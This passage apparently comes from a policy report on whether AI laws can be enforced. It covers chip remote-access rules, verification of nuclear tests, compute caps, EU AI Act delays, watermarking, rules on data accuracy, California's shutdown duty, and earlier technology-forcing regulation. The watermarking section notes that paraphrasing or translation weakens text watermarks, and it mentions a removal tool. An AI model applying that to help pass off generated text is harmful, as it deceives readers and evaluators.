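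Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives about 758 chips, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA attributes to TechCrunch. Like the cluster threshold in Biden's order, this limit is on speed, but it is about 67 times lower. At the 38% utilisation that Meta reported for part of Llama's training, 758 H100s would take a little over 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 11 years to reach 10^26. The limit therefore applies far below the scale of a frontier training run. This fits the rule's aims, which include stopping companies from running advanced models as well as training them.

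A limit on access is also easier to check than a limit on training, because the seller only needs to know how many chips the customer can use and who owns the customer, not what the customer is computing. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, so for these customers someone has to find out what the chips are doing.

According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping anything. A data centre that later starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold needs a licence for chips it already has. Those that were doing so before publication have 90 days, until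 17 February 2027, to get one.

Most of the checking therefore falls to companies that profit from the sale. Officials had already tried this on a smaller scale in January, when a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of some chip exports to China. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has also said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. Location checks help against smuggling, but they don't stop a customer in Shanghai from using a chip in Singapore remotely.

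There is little public evidence of technical consultation before the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council and mentions no engineering study. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual credit as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The threshold is already law, but engineers can still influence it through public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as key subjects for comment.

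The bureau's legal power over remote access is also in doubt. It used to advise that renting out computing was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice. Congress may settle the matter. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill, would ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips.

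### How governments measured nuclear tests

Governments faced the same two tasks, detecting an event and measuring its size, when they tried to limit nuclear tests. In 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships could detect explosions as small as a few kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), with inspectors visiting the sites of suspicious events.

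Their estimate for underground explosions relied heavily on a single American test of 1.7 kilotons. That October, further American tests produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had expected, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. In January 1959, the United States asked to revisit the conclusions, and the Soviet side objected. The experts had reached a technical agreement first, as the politicians wanted, but with too little data to support it.

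The dispute then turned to how many inspections each country would allow. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered two or three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the other's explosions without entering its territory. It banned underground tests only if they spread radioactive debris across a border, and both countries kept conducting them.

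In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. An explosion of that size is easy to detect, so the problem was now to measure it. Seismologists estimate the yield, Y, from the magnitude of the seismic waves, m, with a formula of this kind:

m = a + b × log10(Y)

The constant a depends on the rock. The ground beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the colder, harder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion produced a stronger signal than an American one of the same size. If b is 0.75 and an analyst sets a too low by 0.3, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of nearly 380.

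In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, while many seismologists argued that the administration had not corrected its yield estimates enough for the rock. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the measurements were consistent with Soviet compliance. That August and September, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country measured one explosion at the other's test site. The scientists used seismometers and a cable in the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the rate at which the cable shortened gave them the yield. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a verification protocol that allowed such measurements for larger tests, and the treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after they signed it.

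What the two governments could measure thus influenced what they agreed to ban, but so did their wish to keep testing. The 1974 agreement also allowed for uncertainty, as both sides understood that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. A compute treaty would need a similar allowance for honest errors. A useful exercise, modelled on the joint experiment, would be for each country to run a training job of known size while the other tries to measure it.

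A compute limit would mostly be harder to verify than a limit on nuclear tests. Foreign seismometers record an underground explosion within minutes, whether or not the host country cooperates. The only outward signs of a training run are heat and electricity use, which are common to all data centres. An inspector would have to distinguish forbidden computing from an enormous amount of legal computing on the same chips, whereas seismologists had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Unlike the yield of a bomb, which is a physical quantity, the size of a training run also depends partly on rules about which computing counts.

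A compute limit is easier to check than a nuclear test ban in two ways. A frontier training run lasts for weeks or months, so inspectors have much longer to notice it, and almost all advanced chips come from a few factories that governments can watch. But detecting a violation afterwards is less useful than it is for a nuclear test, because a prohibited model remains usable after the run and anyone who has it can copy it.

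### The case for acting early

This last difference is central to Peter Barnett's argument in *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He asks whether governments could still stop AI development later if they decided that the risks were unacceptable, without assuming that they should stop it now. He concludes that they could lose the ability to stop it without noticing.

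Under the strict cap he has in mind, countries would prohibit training above a set amount of compute and move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory, monitor their use and inspect each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models. The regime would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would otherwise let developers build more capable models without exceeding the cap.

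Barnett argues for starting early on the grounds that preventing training is much easier than containing a finished model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies remained. It would then have to monitor even small clusters everywhere, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

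Barnett classifies the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. They could fix weak monitoring or a lack of political will. Finding chips that have already spread around the world would be difficult, and undoing the release of a dangerous model or a discovery that makes training cheaper would be almost impossible. Today most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so a register would cost less to set up now than later. He adds that governments would need much the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to halt it.

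This is a good argument for keeping records of chips, but a less clear one for the whole system, because chip meters would take years to deploy. Ansari cites estimates that useful numbers of metered chips would be in place in five and a half to eight years. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 420 in five and a half years and about 6,600 in eight. Even after five and a half years, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take only about 2.4 × 10^22. A company or government could do that on a small cluster of unmetered chips bought years earlier. Barnett accepts that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need restrictions on research, so the meters depend on a much more intrusive policy.

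Privacy is a serious objection to that policy. Checking the ownership of a few very large customers affects hardly anyone, and counting their chip-hours reveals little about their work. But Barnett also discusses tracking AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Many people who would accept a register of data centres would reject that. If a dangerous model already existed, governments might also want to monitor how people use AI. *Beyond Training* notes that checks on individual queries intrude on users much more directly than checks on training runs.

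The cost also rises steeply with the level of assurance. Reports on chip sales are cheap, and half a percent of a chip's transistors is not much to give up. Moving chips into monitored data centres would be expensive for their owners. If rival governments didn't trust the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch off the chips, ending any useful work they were doing, and let foreign inspectors confirm that they are off. A government might think these measures worth the money if it considers catastrophe likely, but would have trouble justifying any of them if it doesn't.

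Supporters of a cap worry about evasion as much as opponents do. Governments may have large numbers of AI chips in secret military sites that they will not open to rivals, and Ansari found no inference mechanism adequate against a highly capable state. But an agreement can be useful without catching every violation. If it forced a violator to use fewer chips and hide the work from its own engineers, the violation would be slower and riskier. Whether that is enough depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. Barnett cites estimates of efficiency gains ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so nobody can say how long a given level of monitoring would remain adequate.

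## What happened when AI laws required what engineers could not yet deliver?

Lawmakers delayed or weakened the requirement in each of five recent cases. In 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months because the technical standards were late. It also gave providers of existing systems four extra months to start marking AI-generated content. Earlier, European legislators and Chinese regulators dropped demands for faultless training data, and California's legislature narrowed a duty to shut down AI models. In every case, experts knew about the problem beforehand. Corrections during drafting caused little disruption, but the postponement of the high-risk rules took effect only six days before the deadline, after companies had spent months preparing for it.

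| Requirement | What was missing | What lawmakers did | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Standards, guidance and national authorities | Moved the dates | Six days before the deadline |
| EU marking of AI-generated content | An agreed way to measure success, and a reliable mark for short or reworded text | Gave existing systems four more months | Six days before the deadline |
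| EU training data "free of errors" | Any method of achieving it | Added "to the best extent possible" | During drafting |
| China's guarantee of accurate training data | Any method of achieving it | Required improvement instead | During drafting |
| California's full shutdown | Any way to switch off copies that others had downloaded | Limited it to copies under the developer's control | During drafting |

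Extra time suited the high-risk rules, whose main problem was timing. It helps less with marking, because people disagree about how to measure success. No extension would have made the data and shutdown duties technically feasible as first drafted.

### High-risk systems without standards

The AI Act's high-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as lifts and medical devices. Providers of both must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The original deadlines were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I.

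Engineers could already meet some of these duties, such as keeping logs. It was much less clear how accurate a system that ranks job applicants has to be, or how to test it, and legislators were relying on harmonised standards to settle both questions. The standards are voluntary, so the duties could have applied without them, but each company would then have had to choose its own tests and hope the regulator accepted them.

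The gap was more serious for face recognition and other biometric systems. Under Article 43 of the act, a provider can assess such a system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications. Otherwise the provider needs a certificate from an approved outside body, and governments were also late to set up the process for approving those bodies.

A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the AI standards. The blogger adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the organisations' limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start. The committee is also one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, and it works by consensus. Some of the act's requirements were new, so the committee could not simply adapt existing international standards.

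People close to the work expected the delay. The same blogger predicted that CEN and CENELEC would probably not adopt the standards before 2026, and that some drafts would be open for public comment in 2025. In March 2025, sixteen months before the first deadline and when the standards were still only drafts, *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reported on interviews with 23 organisations, including the AI companies Mistral and Helsing.

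According to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, the standards bodies missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and set a new target of late 2026. The Commission then missed its own deadline for guidance on high-risk systems. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that policymakers should give companies the same extra time they had given themselves.

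To catch up, the standards bodies asked the committee in October 2025 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A small group can write faster, but companies left out of the drafting may find that the standard doesn't fit their products.

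In Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union moved the start of Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and of Annex I duties to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry.

### A sensible correction, or time bought?

The legislators argue that keeping the original date would have raised costs considerably for no good reason. This is partly persuasive, because a company that built its own tests in early 2026 might have had to replace them when the standards arrived, and small companies could least afford to do the work twice. The technical requirements stayed largely the same, so the public should eventually get the protection the act was meant to provide.

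Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gained more time. She argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a later date doesn't fix this. Someone who wants strict rules could object instead that the delay leaves people unprotected while companies keep selling the systems.

The legislators solved some problems, such as by moving AI in machinery to that industry's own safety law and simplifying the paperwork for smaller companies. But the new dates are fixed, with no guarantee that the standards will be ready. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must also review each standard before companies can rely on it in law. If CEN and CENELEC publish at the end of 2026 and the review takes six months, companies will have about five months to apply the standards before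 the Annex III duties begin. The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due only three months before those duties begin.

The delay is a reasonable correction if the committee mainly lacked time. But the blogger's point about new requirements suggests that the committee is late partly because nobody knows how to measure some of what the act requires. If so, the same problem could return in 2027.

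The postponement also lets more systems avoid the duties even after they begin. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Under the new regulation, a single unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without complying. Under the original date, the same tool would have had to comply from its first day. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

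### How marking works

Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) points out that this duty falls on providers of AI systems, such as apps and web tools, and not on developers of the models inside them. Open-source systems are not exempt. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model is responsible for the marking, even though the model's developer is often better placed to add it.

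One method is signed metadata, a record attached to the file that identifies the content as AI-generated. The provider's software computes a short code from the content and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since. The main weakness, described in ChannelNews' *AI Act*, is that the record can disappear when someone converts the file, takes a screenshot or reposts it. A missing record therefore doesn't show that a person made the content.

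The other method is a watermark in the content itself. The software marks an image by changing pixels too slightly for anyone to see, and marks text by influencing the choice of words. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that when several next tokens are acceptable, the model is slightly more likely to choose those selected by a secret key. A detector with the same key counts how often those tokens appear.

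A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose the key favours half of all tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured tokens about half the time, so a text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a watermarked text contains 130, its score is:

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

Only about one human text in 90,000 would score that high by chance. If a text has 50 tokens and the same share of favoured tokens (65%), the score falls to 2.1, which about one human text in 60 would reach. A university that used 2.1 as its cut-off would wrongly flag about 17,000 of a million short answers that students wrote themselves.

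### What the tests found

Google has used a text watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024 and has published the method. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version on two downloadable models. For prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random starting number used to pick words. For code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and by too little to measure on the other. But the detector did barely better than chance on code, because the next token in code is often nearly certain, which leaves the watermark few choices to influence.

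Users who feared that watermarks would ruin their code were therefore mostly wrong, at least about this method. The regulator has more reason to worry, because watermarks are of little use if they can't be detected. Earlier research reviewed by Nemecek and colleagues found that text watermarks usually survive light editing, but that paraphrasing and translation greatly weaken them. Someone who wants to pass off a model's essay as their own can ask another model to paraphrase it.

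### What the code of practice asks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can comply. Companies that sign it must use both signed metadata and a watermark for audio, images, video and text inside files such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, but signatories must watermark plain text of more than 200 tokens, even though the watermark may be less reliable.

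Signatories must also provide a free detector, but for plain text they may restrict it to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and the police, until the technology improves. The restriction is a fair response to the risk of false accusations. But it may leave ordinary readers unable to check whether a chatbot wrote an article, even though the code's stated aim is to help people tell the difference.

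The code sets no numerical pass mark for robustness. There are no recognised benchmarks, so companies test their systems against their own, subject to review by the authorities. One provider could call its watermark robust if it survives changes to 10% of the words, while another might test with 30%. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) finds that no part of the EU's framework defines robustness in numbers.

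"Effective" has more than one meaning, so a company could meet one definition and fail another. Under the code, a system is effective if people can get and understand the detector's results, while *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) relates effectiveness to the watermark's impact on the model.

Researchers are still working on better measures. *Watermarking* (2026), published in October, two months after the duty began, proposes a certificate and a detector report that would show how much evidence a particular text contains. An average score can hide that a detector works well on long essays but badly on short answers.

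### Marking before anyone can check it

The obligation began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the final code appeared on 10 June, so companies had less than eight weeks to apply it to new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, because legislators wanted to give their providers time to adapt without disrupting the market.

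About 190 companies and other organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Those that don't sign have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company could in principle be fined heavily for missing a level of robustness that nobody has specified, although the words "as far as this is technically feasible" would give it a defence.

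In August, Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after the start date would watermark all its text with a method based on SynthID-Text, and that users could not turn it off. Some users objected that the watermark would make the text worse or secretly identify them, and the business press reported cancelled subscriptions. Within a week, more than 10,000 people had bookmarked a tool on the software site GitHub that was advertised as a way to remove the watermark, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

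Anthropic replied that the watermark had no practical effect on quality and carried no identifying information. Outsiders can't confirm either claim. To check quality, they would need output from the same model with and without the watermark. To check privacy, they would need to know how Anthropic assigns its keys. A company that used a different key for each customer could trace a text by finding which key matched, without adding anything to the text. The published method doesn't work this way, but outsiders can't tell whether a company's own version does. They could test one other claim on the real system, that it inserts no hidden characters, and their results were consistent with it.

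Nemecek and colleagues argue that this inability to check is a worse failure of governance than any flaw in watermarking itself. To make checking possible, they recommend that companies release matched samples and disclose their settings, and that accredited auditors examine the rest. The four-month grace period provided none of these measures.

Engineers had warned about text in particular. In 2024 OpenAI said it had built a text watermark but not released it because people could remove it, even a low error rate would wrongly flag many texts at scale, and it could unfairly burden non-native speakers who use AI to write. The company also had an interest in the outcome, as it reportedly feared that a watermark would reduce use of ChatGPT, according to *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026). But its technical objections were sound, and the later tests support the objection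 that people could remove the watermark.

EU lawmakers kept the marking requirement for text, while the code's drafters, who worked with developers of marking techniques, made allowances for the limits of marking text. That was probably better than exempting text altogether, since a watermark is still detectable when people copy long passages unchanged. The same gap between law and engineering exists elsewhere. Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 bills and laws, mostly American, and found important disconnects between the policies' assumptions and what the techniques can do.

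### Training data "free of errors"

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No large dataset meets that description. In March 2021, a month before the proposal, Curtis Northcutt and two colleagues estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test datasets were wrong. In the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for a decade to compare systems, they estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong.

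More checking would remove some of these errors, but it can't settle cases where experts disagree, such as when two radiologists read the same scan differently. It is also hard to say what "complete" would mean for a collection of faces or job applications.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, added "to the best extent possible" in December 2022. The European Parliament wanted data to be "appropriately vetted for errors". The final Article 10 uses the Council's wording and requires data to be only "sufficiently" representative. Parliament's wording would arguably have been easier to enforce, because an inspector can ask for proof that a company checked its data, whereas under the Council's wording the inspector has to decide how few errors were possible.

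China went through the same process much faster. In April 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI. They would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, and required generated content to be true and accurate. If a system produced prohibited content, the provider would have had three months to retrain the model to prevent a repeat.

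A developer of a large language model could not have guaranteed that its training text was accurate. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, and a person checking 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 99,000 years to finish. Much of the text would also be fiction, opinion or argument, to which "accurate" hardly applies. Engineers also can't guarantee that a model trained on accurate text won't make things up.

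The final rules, published that July, require providers to take effective measures to improve the quality and accuracy of their training data. Providers must also take measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. They still have to correct a model that produces prohibited content, but no longer within three months. The regulator had invited public comments on the draft, so technical objections probably contributed to the changes, though the government also wanted to encourage China's AI industry.

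In both places the requirement changed before anyone had to comply, so the mistake wasted little more than drafting time. But the revisions replaced a technical problem with a measurement problem, because neither the EU's "the best extent possible" nor China's "improve" sets a point at which a developer has done enough. In the EU, that point depends partly on the delayed standards. China's cybersecurity standards committee gave a partial answer in February 2024, when it said that a developer checking its data by hand should sample at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must pass. This rule is easy to apply, but it tests for illegal and harmful content, so a dataset full of factual mistakes could pass.

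Data protection law was one obstacle to better data in Europe. It strictly limits the use of information about people's ethnicity, without which a company can't easily check whether its data treats ethnic groups fairly. The original act let providers of high-risk systems use such information to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The 2026 amendments made this duty easier to fulfil, without lowering it, by extending the permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models.

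### California's shutdown duty

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from training the largest models until they could carry out a "full shutdown". In the version Senator Wiener introduced, this meant stopping the model and every copy and derivative of it.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down. But some developers, such as Meta, let anyone download a model's trained parameters. The developer then has no connection to the copies and usually doesn't know where they are. It could build in a check that requires authorisation before the model runs, but anyone with the parameters can run them using software without the check. A reliable remote shutdown would probably need chips that block unauthorised models, and no such system was in general use.

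Developers of open models therefore argued that the duty amounted to a ban on releasing the largest models openly. This was a fair reading of the original text, though the bill contained no explicit ban. The objection concerned future models more than existing ones, since training Llama 3.1 405B took less than half of the 10^26 operations at which the bill began to apply.

The legislature accepted the point and amended the definition so that a full shutdown covered the training of the model, and covered copies and derivatives only if the developer controlled them. The final bill also required developers to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which is sensible if, for example, a hospital or a power company depends on the model.

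Supporters answered further criticism by pointing to this change. They said the developer of an open model would have to be able to stop its own training run and service, but not copies on other people's computers. Even so, in August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead California's expert working group, wrote in *Fortune* that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. By then her objection was mostly out of date for models that people download. It still applied in part to companies that build products on a model running on the developer's servers, though such a developer can withdraw its service without any law.

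The amendment made the shutdown duty feasible by excluding the cases where it would have been hardest to fulfil and perhaps most useful. Developers would no longer have to shut down copies of a dangerous model that had been stolen or openly released. Supporters could answer that the bill also required developers to protect models against theft and to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm before releasing them. It is better to impose the duty at that earlier stage, because a developer can still decide not to release a model but can't recall one after release, though this depends on tests finding the danger in time.

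The warning came while the bill was still in the legislature, so no developer had to comply with the original version. The main harm was political, as supporters spent part of the summer defending a clause they had already narrowed. SB 53, which California enacted the following year, contains no shutdown duty.

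## Can a law demand what is not yet feasible and succeed?

A law can demand more than current technology delivers and still succeed, though often late. American plastics makers said they could never meet a 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, then met it in about eighteen months. Carmakers were five or six years late in meeting two of the three emission limits that Congress set in 1970, and railways finished an automatic braking system five years after a 2015 deadline. Technology-forcing rules seem to work best when firms can measure progress towards a number and engineers already know roughly how to reach it. Some AI safeguards meet those conditions, but proven alignment does not, because there is no accepted test of whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developers intended.

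### The 90% cut in car emissions

Congress first tried a gentler approach, a 1965 law that let the government set car emission standards existing technology could meet. Carmakers made slow progress under it. According to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court ruling from the D.C. Circuit, the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled.

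On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act. Starting with the 1975 model year, cars had to emit hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide at levels at least 90% below the 1970 limits, and stay that clean for 50,000 miles. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Ford's Lee Iacocca had warned that the bill could stop car production in January 1975.

Manufacturers could apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year suspension. They had to show that they had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available. The suspension also had to be essential to the public interest, and a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences must not have found that the technology was available.

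Five companies applied in spring 1972. The EPA had data on 500 test cars, of which only one met both limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles. The agency refused the suspension anyway, because it predicted that the companies could comply. It used this formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To predict a car's emissions at 50,000 miles, the EPA multiplied its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, that factor averaged 0.80, which meant the EPA expected the cars to get cleaner with age. The Academy used 2.5. If a car emits 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor gives 0.22 grams at 50,000 miles, about half the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's gives 0.68, well above it. General Motors had hardly tested the best type of catalyst, so the EPA predicted the emissions of a hypothetical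 car with a General Motors engine, using catalyst results mostly from Fords.

The Academy had reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology was not yet available. It thought the larger manufacturers might still qualify if drivers replaced their catalysts, petrol contained very little lead and regulators averaged emissions across cars.

In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit told the EPA to reconsider its refusal to delay emission limits by a year. The judges agreed that the agency could rely on unfinished technology, but it had to show that its forecast was reliable. They also weighed the harm of wrongly refusing a delay against the harm of wrongly granting one. An EPA official had argued that refusing was safer, because the agency could relax the limits later if the technology failed but could hardly tighten them again. The judges objected that late relief would hurt whichever company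 had done the most to comply. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and because emission controls made cars less pleasant to drive, relaxing the limits at the last minute would leave Ford selling cars that drove worse than its rival's. A year's delay would do little environmental harm by comparison, since 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons than uncontrolled cars.

The EPA granted the suspension that April, with interim limits about half those for 1974 models and stricter ones in California. To meet them, manufacturers fitted most 1975 models with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. The EPA had already ordered fuel companies to make nearly lead-free petrol widely available, because lead ruins catalysts. It then also suspended the nitrogen oxide limit for a year, and Congress and the EPA postponed the limits several more times.

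| Pollutant | Original limit | When it finally applied |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile, 1975 models | 1980 models |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile, 1975 models | 1981 models, with waivers for some until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile, 1976 models | 1.0 gram from 1981; 0.4 phased in from 1994 |

Carmakers therefore missed every original deadline. The law still achieved much more than its predecessor, because within four years most new American cars had a device that no manufacturer sold in 1970.

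### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich told the government that three workers from one of its plants had died of a rare liver cancer, and reports of ten more deaths in the industry followed. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal exposure limit from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50 ppm in April, then to an eight-hour average of 1 ppm in October, about the lowest level that instruments could reliably detect.

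The manufacturers sued, arguing that engineering could never reduce exposure to 1 ppm. A government consultant largely agreed, expecting serious difficulty below 2–5 ppm in plants that made the gas and below 10–15 ppm in plants that made PVC.

The Second Circuit upheld the limit in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). The court noted that companies had made similar predictions about the 50 ppm limit and then improved greatly within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months. If engineering fell short, workers could wear respirators, so a plant that missed the limit would not have to close.

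*OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a legal commentary in Environmental Law Reporter, describes the judges' treatment of feasibility as almost cursory. The criticism is fair, because no plant had yet reached 1 ppm and the judges were extrapolating from a trend. But they were right that the industry could comply. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, reports that it did so in about 18 months, although OSHA had allowed up to seven years.

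Companies mostly used methods they had discussed during the dispute, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation and automating work. They also adopted a new process, which one company put on the market within a year, for stripping leftover gas out of PVC. New production methods largely ended the need for workers to climb into reactors and scrape them clean, which had been one of the main sources of exposure.

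### Predicted and actual costs

The Office of Technology Assessment compared what OSHA had expected from eight workplace rules with what happened. The costs for five of them compare as follows.

| Rule | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Compliance was easier than expected |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Mills replaced old machinery |
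| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year | Foundries changed their resins instead of adding ventilation |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more | Many hospitals went further than the rule required |
| Lead in smelters that recycle scrap, 1978 | $150 million in equipment | At most $20 million | Most smelters did not install the equipment |

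OSHA itself made most of these predictions, and its consultant produced the vinyl chloride figure, so exaggeration by companies does not explain most of the errors. OSHA had to defend its rules in court, so it based its estimates on conventional equipment that it could show would work. Companies then found cheaper methods. Textile mills were also modernising to compete with foreign producers, and the new machines happened to produce less dust. The eight rules are not a representative sample, although the study deliberately included many that looked expensive or difficult.

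The lead rule shows that low spending can also mean failure. OSHA cut the limit for lead in the air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre and gave these smelters five years to comply. OSHA was relying partly on a new type of smelter and a chemical process still in development. The only American plant of the new type went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and the chemical process was still not ready a decade later. Lead prices also fell sharply, so the smelters had less money for equipment. By 1994 most of them still exceeded even the old limit. But their workers had much less lead in their blood, because of respirators, protective clothing, better hygiene and a general decline in lead pollution.

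### What "feasible" means in court

The law behind these workplace rules requires OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In the vinyl chloride case, the Second Circuit held that the agency could require companies to develop new technology. OSHA did not have to show that every workplace would comply. OSHA expected that plants would eventually reach 1 ppm for most jobs, most of the time.

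The textile industry later argued that a rule's costs must also be reasonable in relation to its benefits. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981) and took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done". Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except whether the protection was achievable. This test is stricter than Britain's "reasonably practicable", which takes cost into account.

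A rule also had to be economically feasible. OSHA judged this for the industry as a whole, and accepted that some weaker firms might close rather than comply. Feasibility also limited how much protection workers got. A union wanted a limit of 100 micrograms of cotton dust per cubic metre in yarn-making, but OSHA set it at 200 because it thought the industry could not go lower. Even at 200, it expected 13% of yarn workers to have at least a mild form of brown lung, the disease the dust causes, compared with 25% at the industry's proposed limit of 500.

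Congress included the word "feasible" because some senators feared that the law would otherwise require absolute safety. One of them warned that such a requirement, taken literally, could close every business in the country.

### Automatic train control

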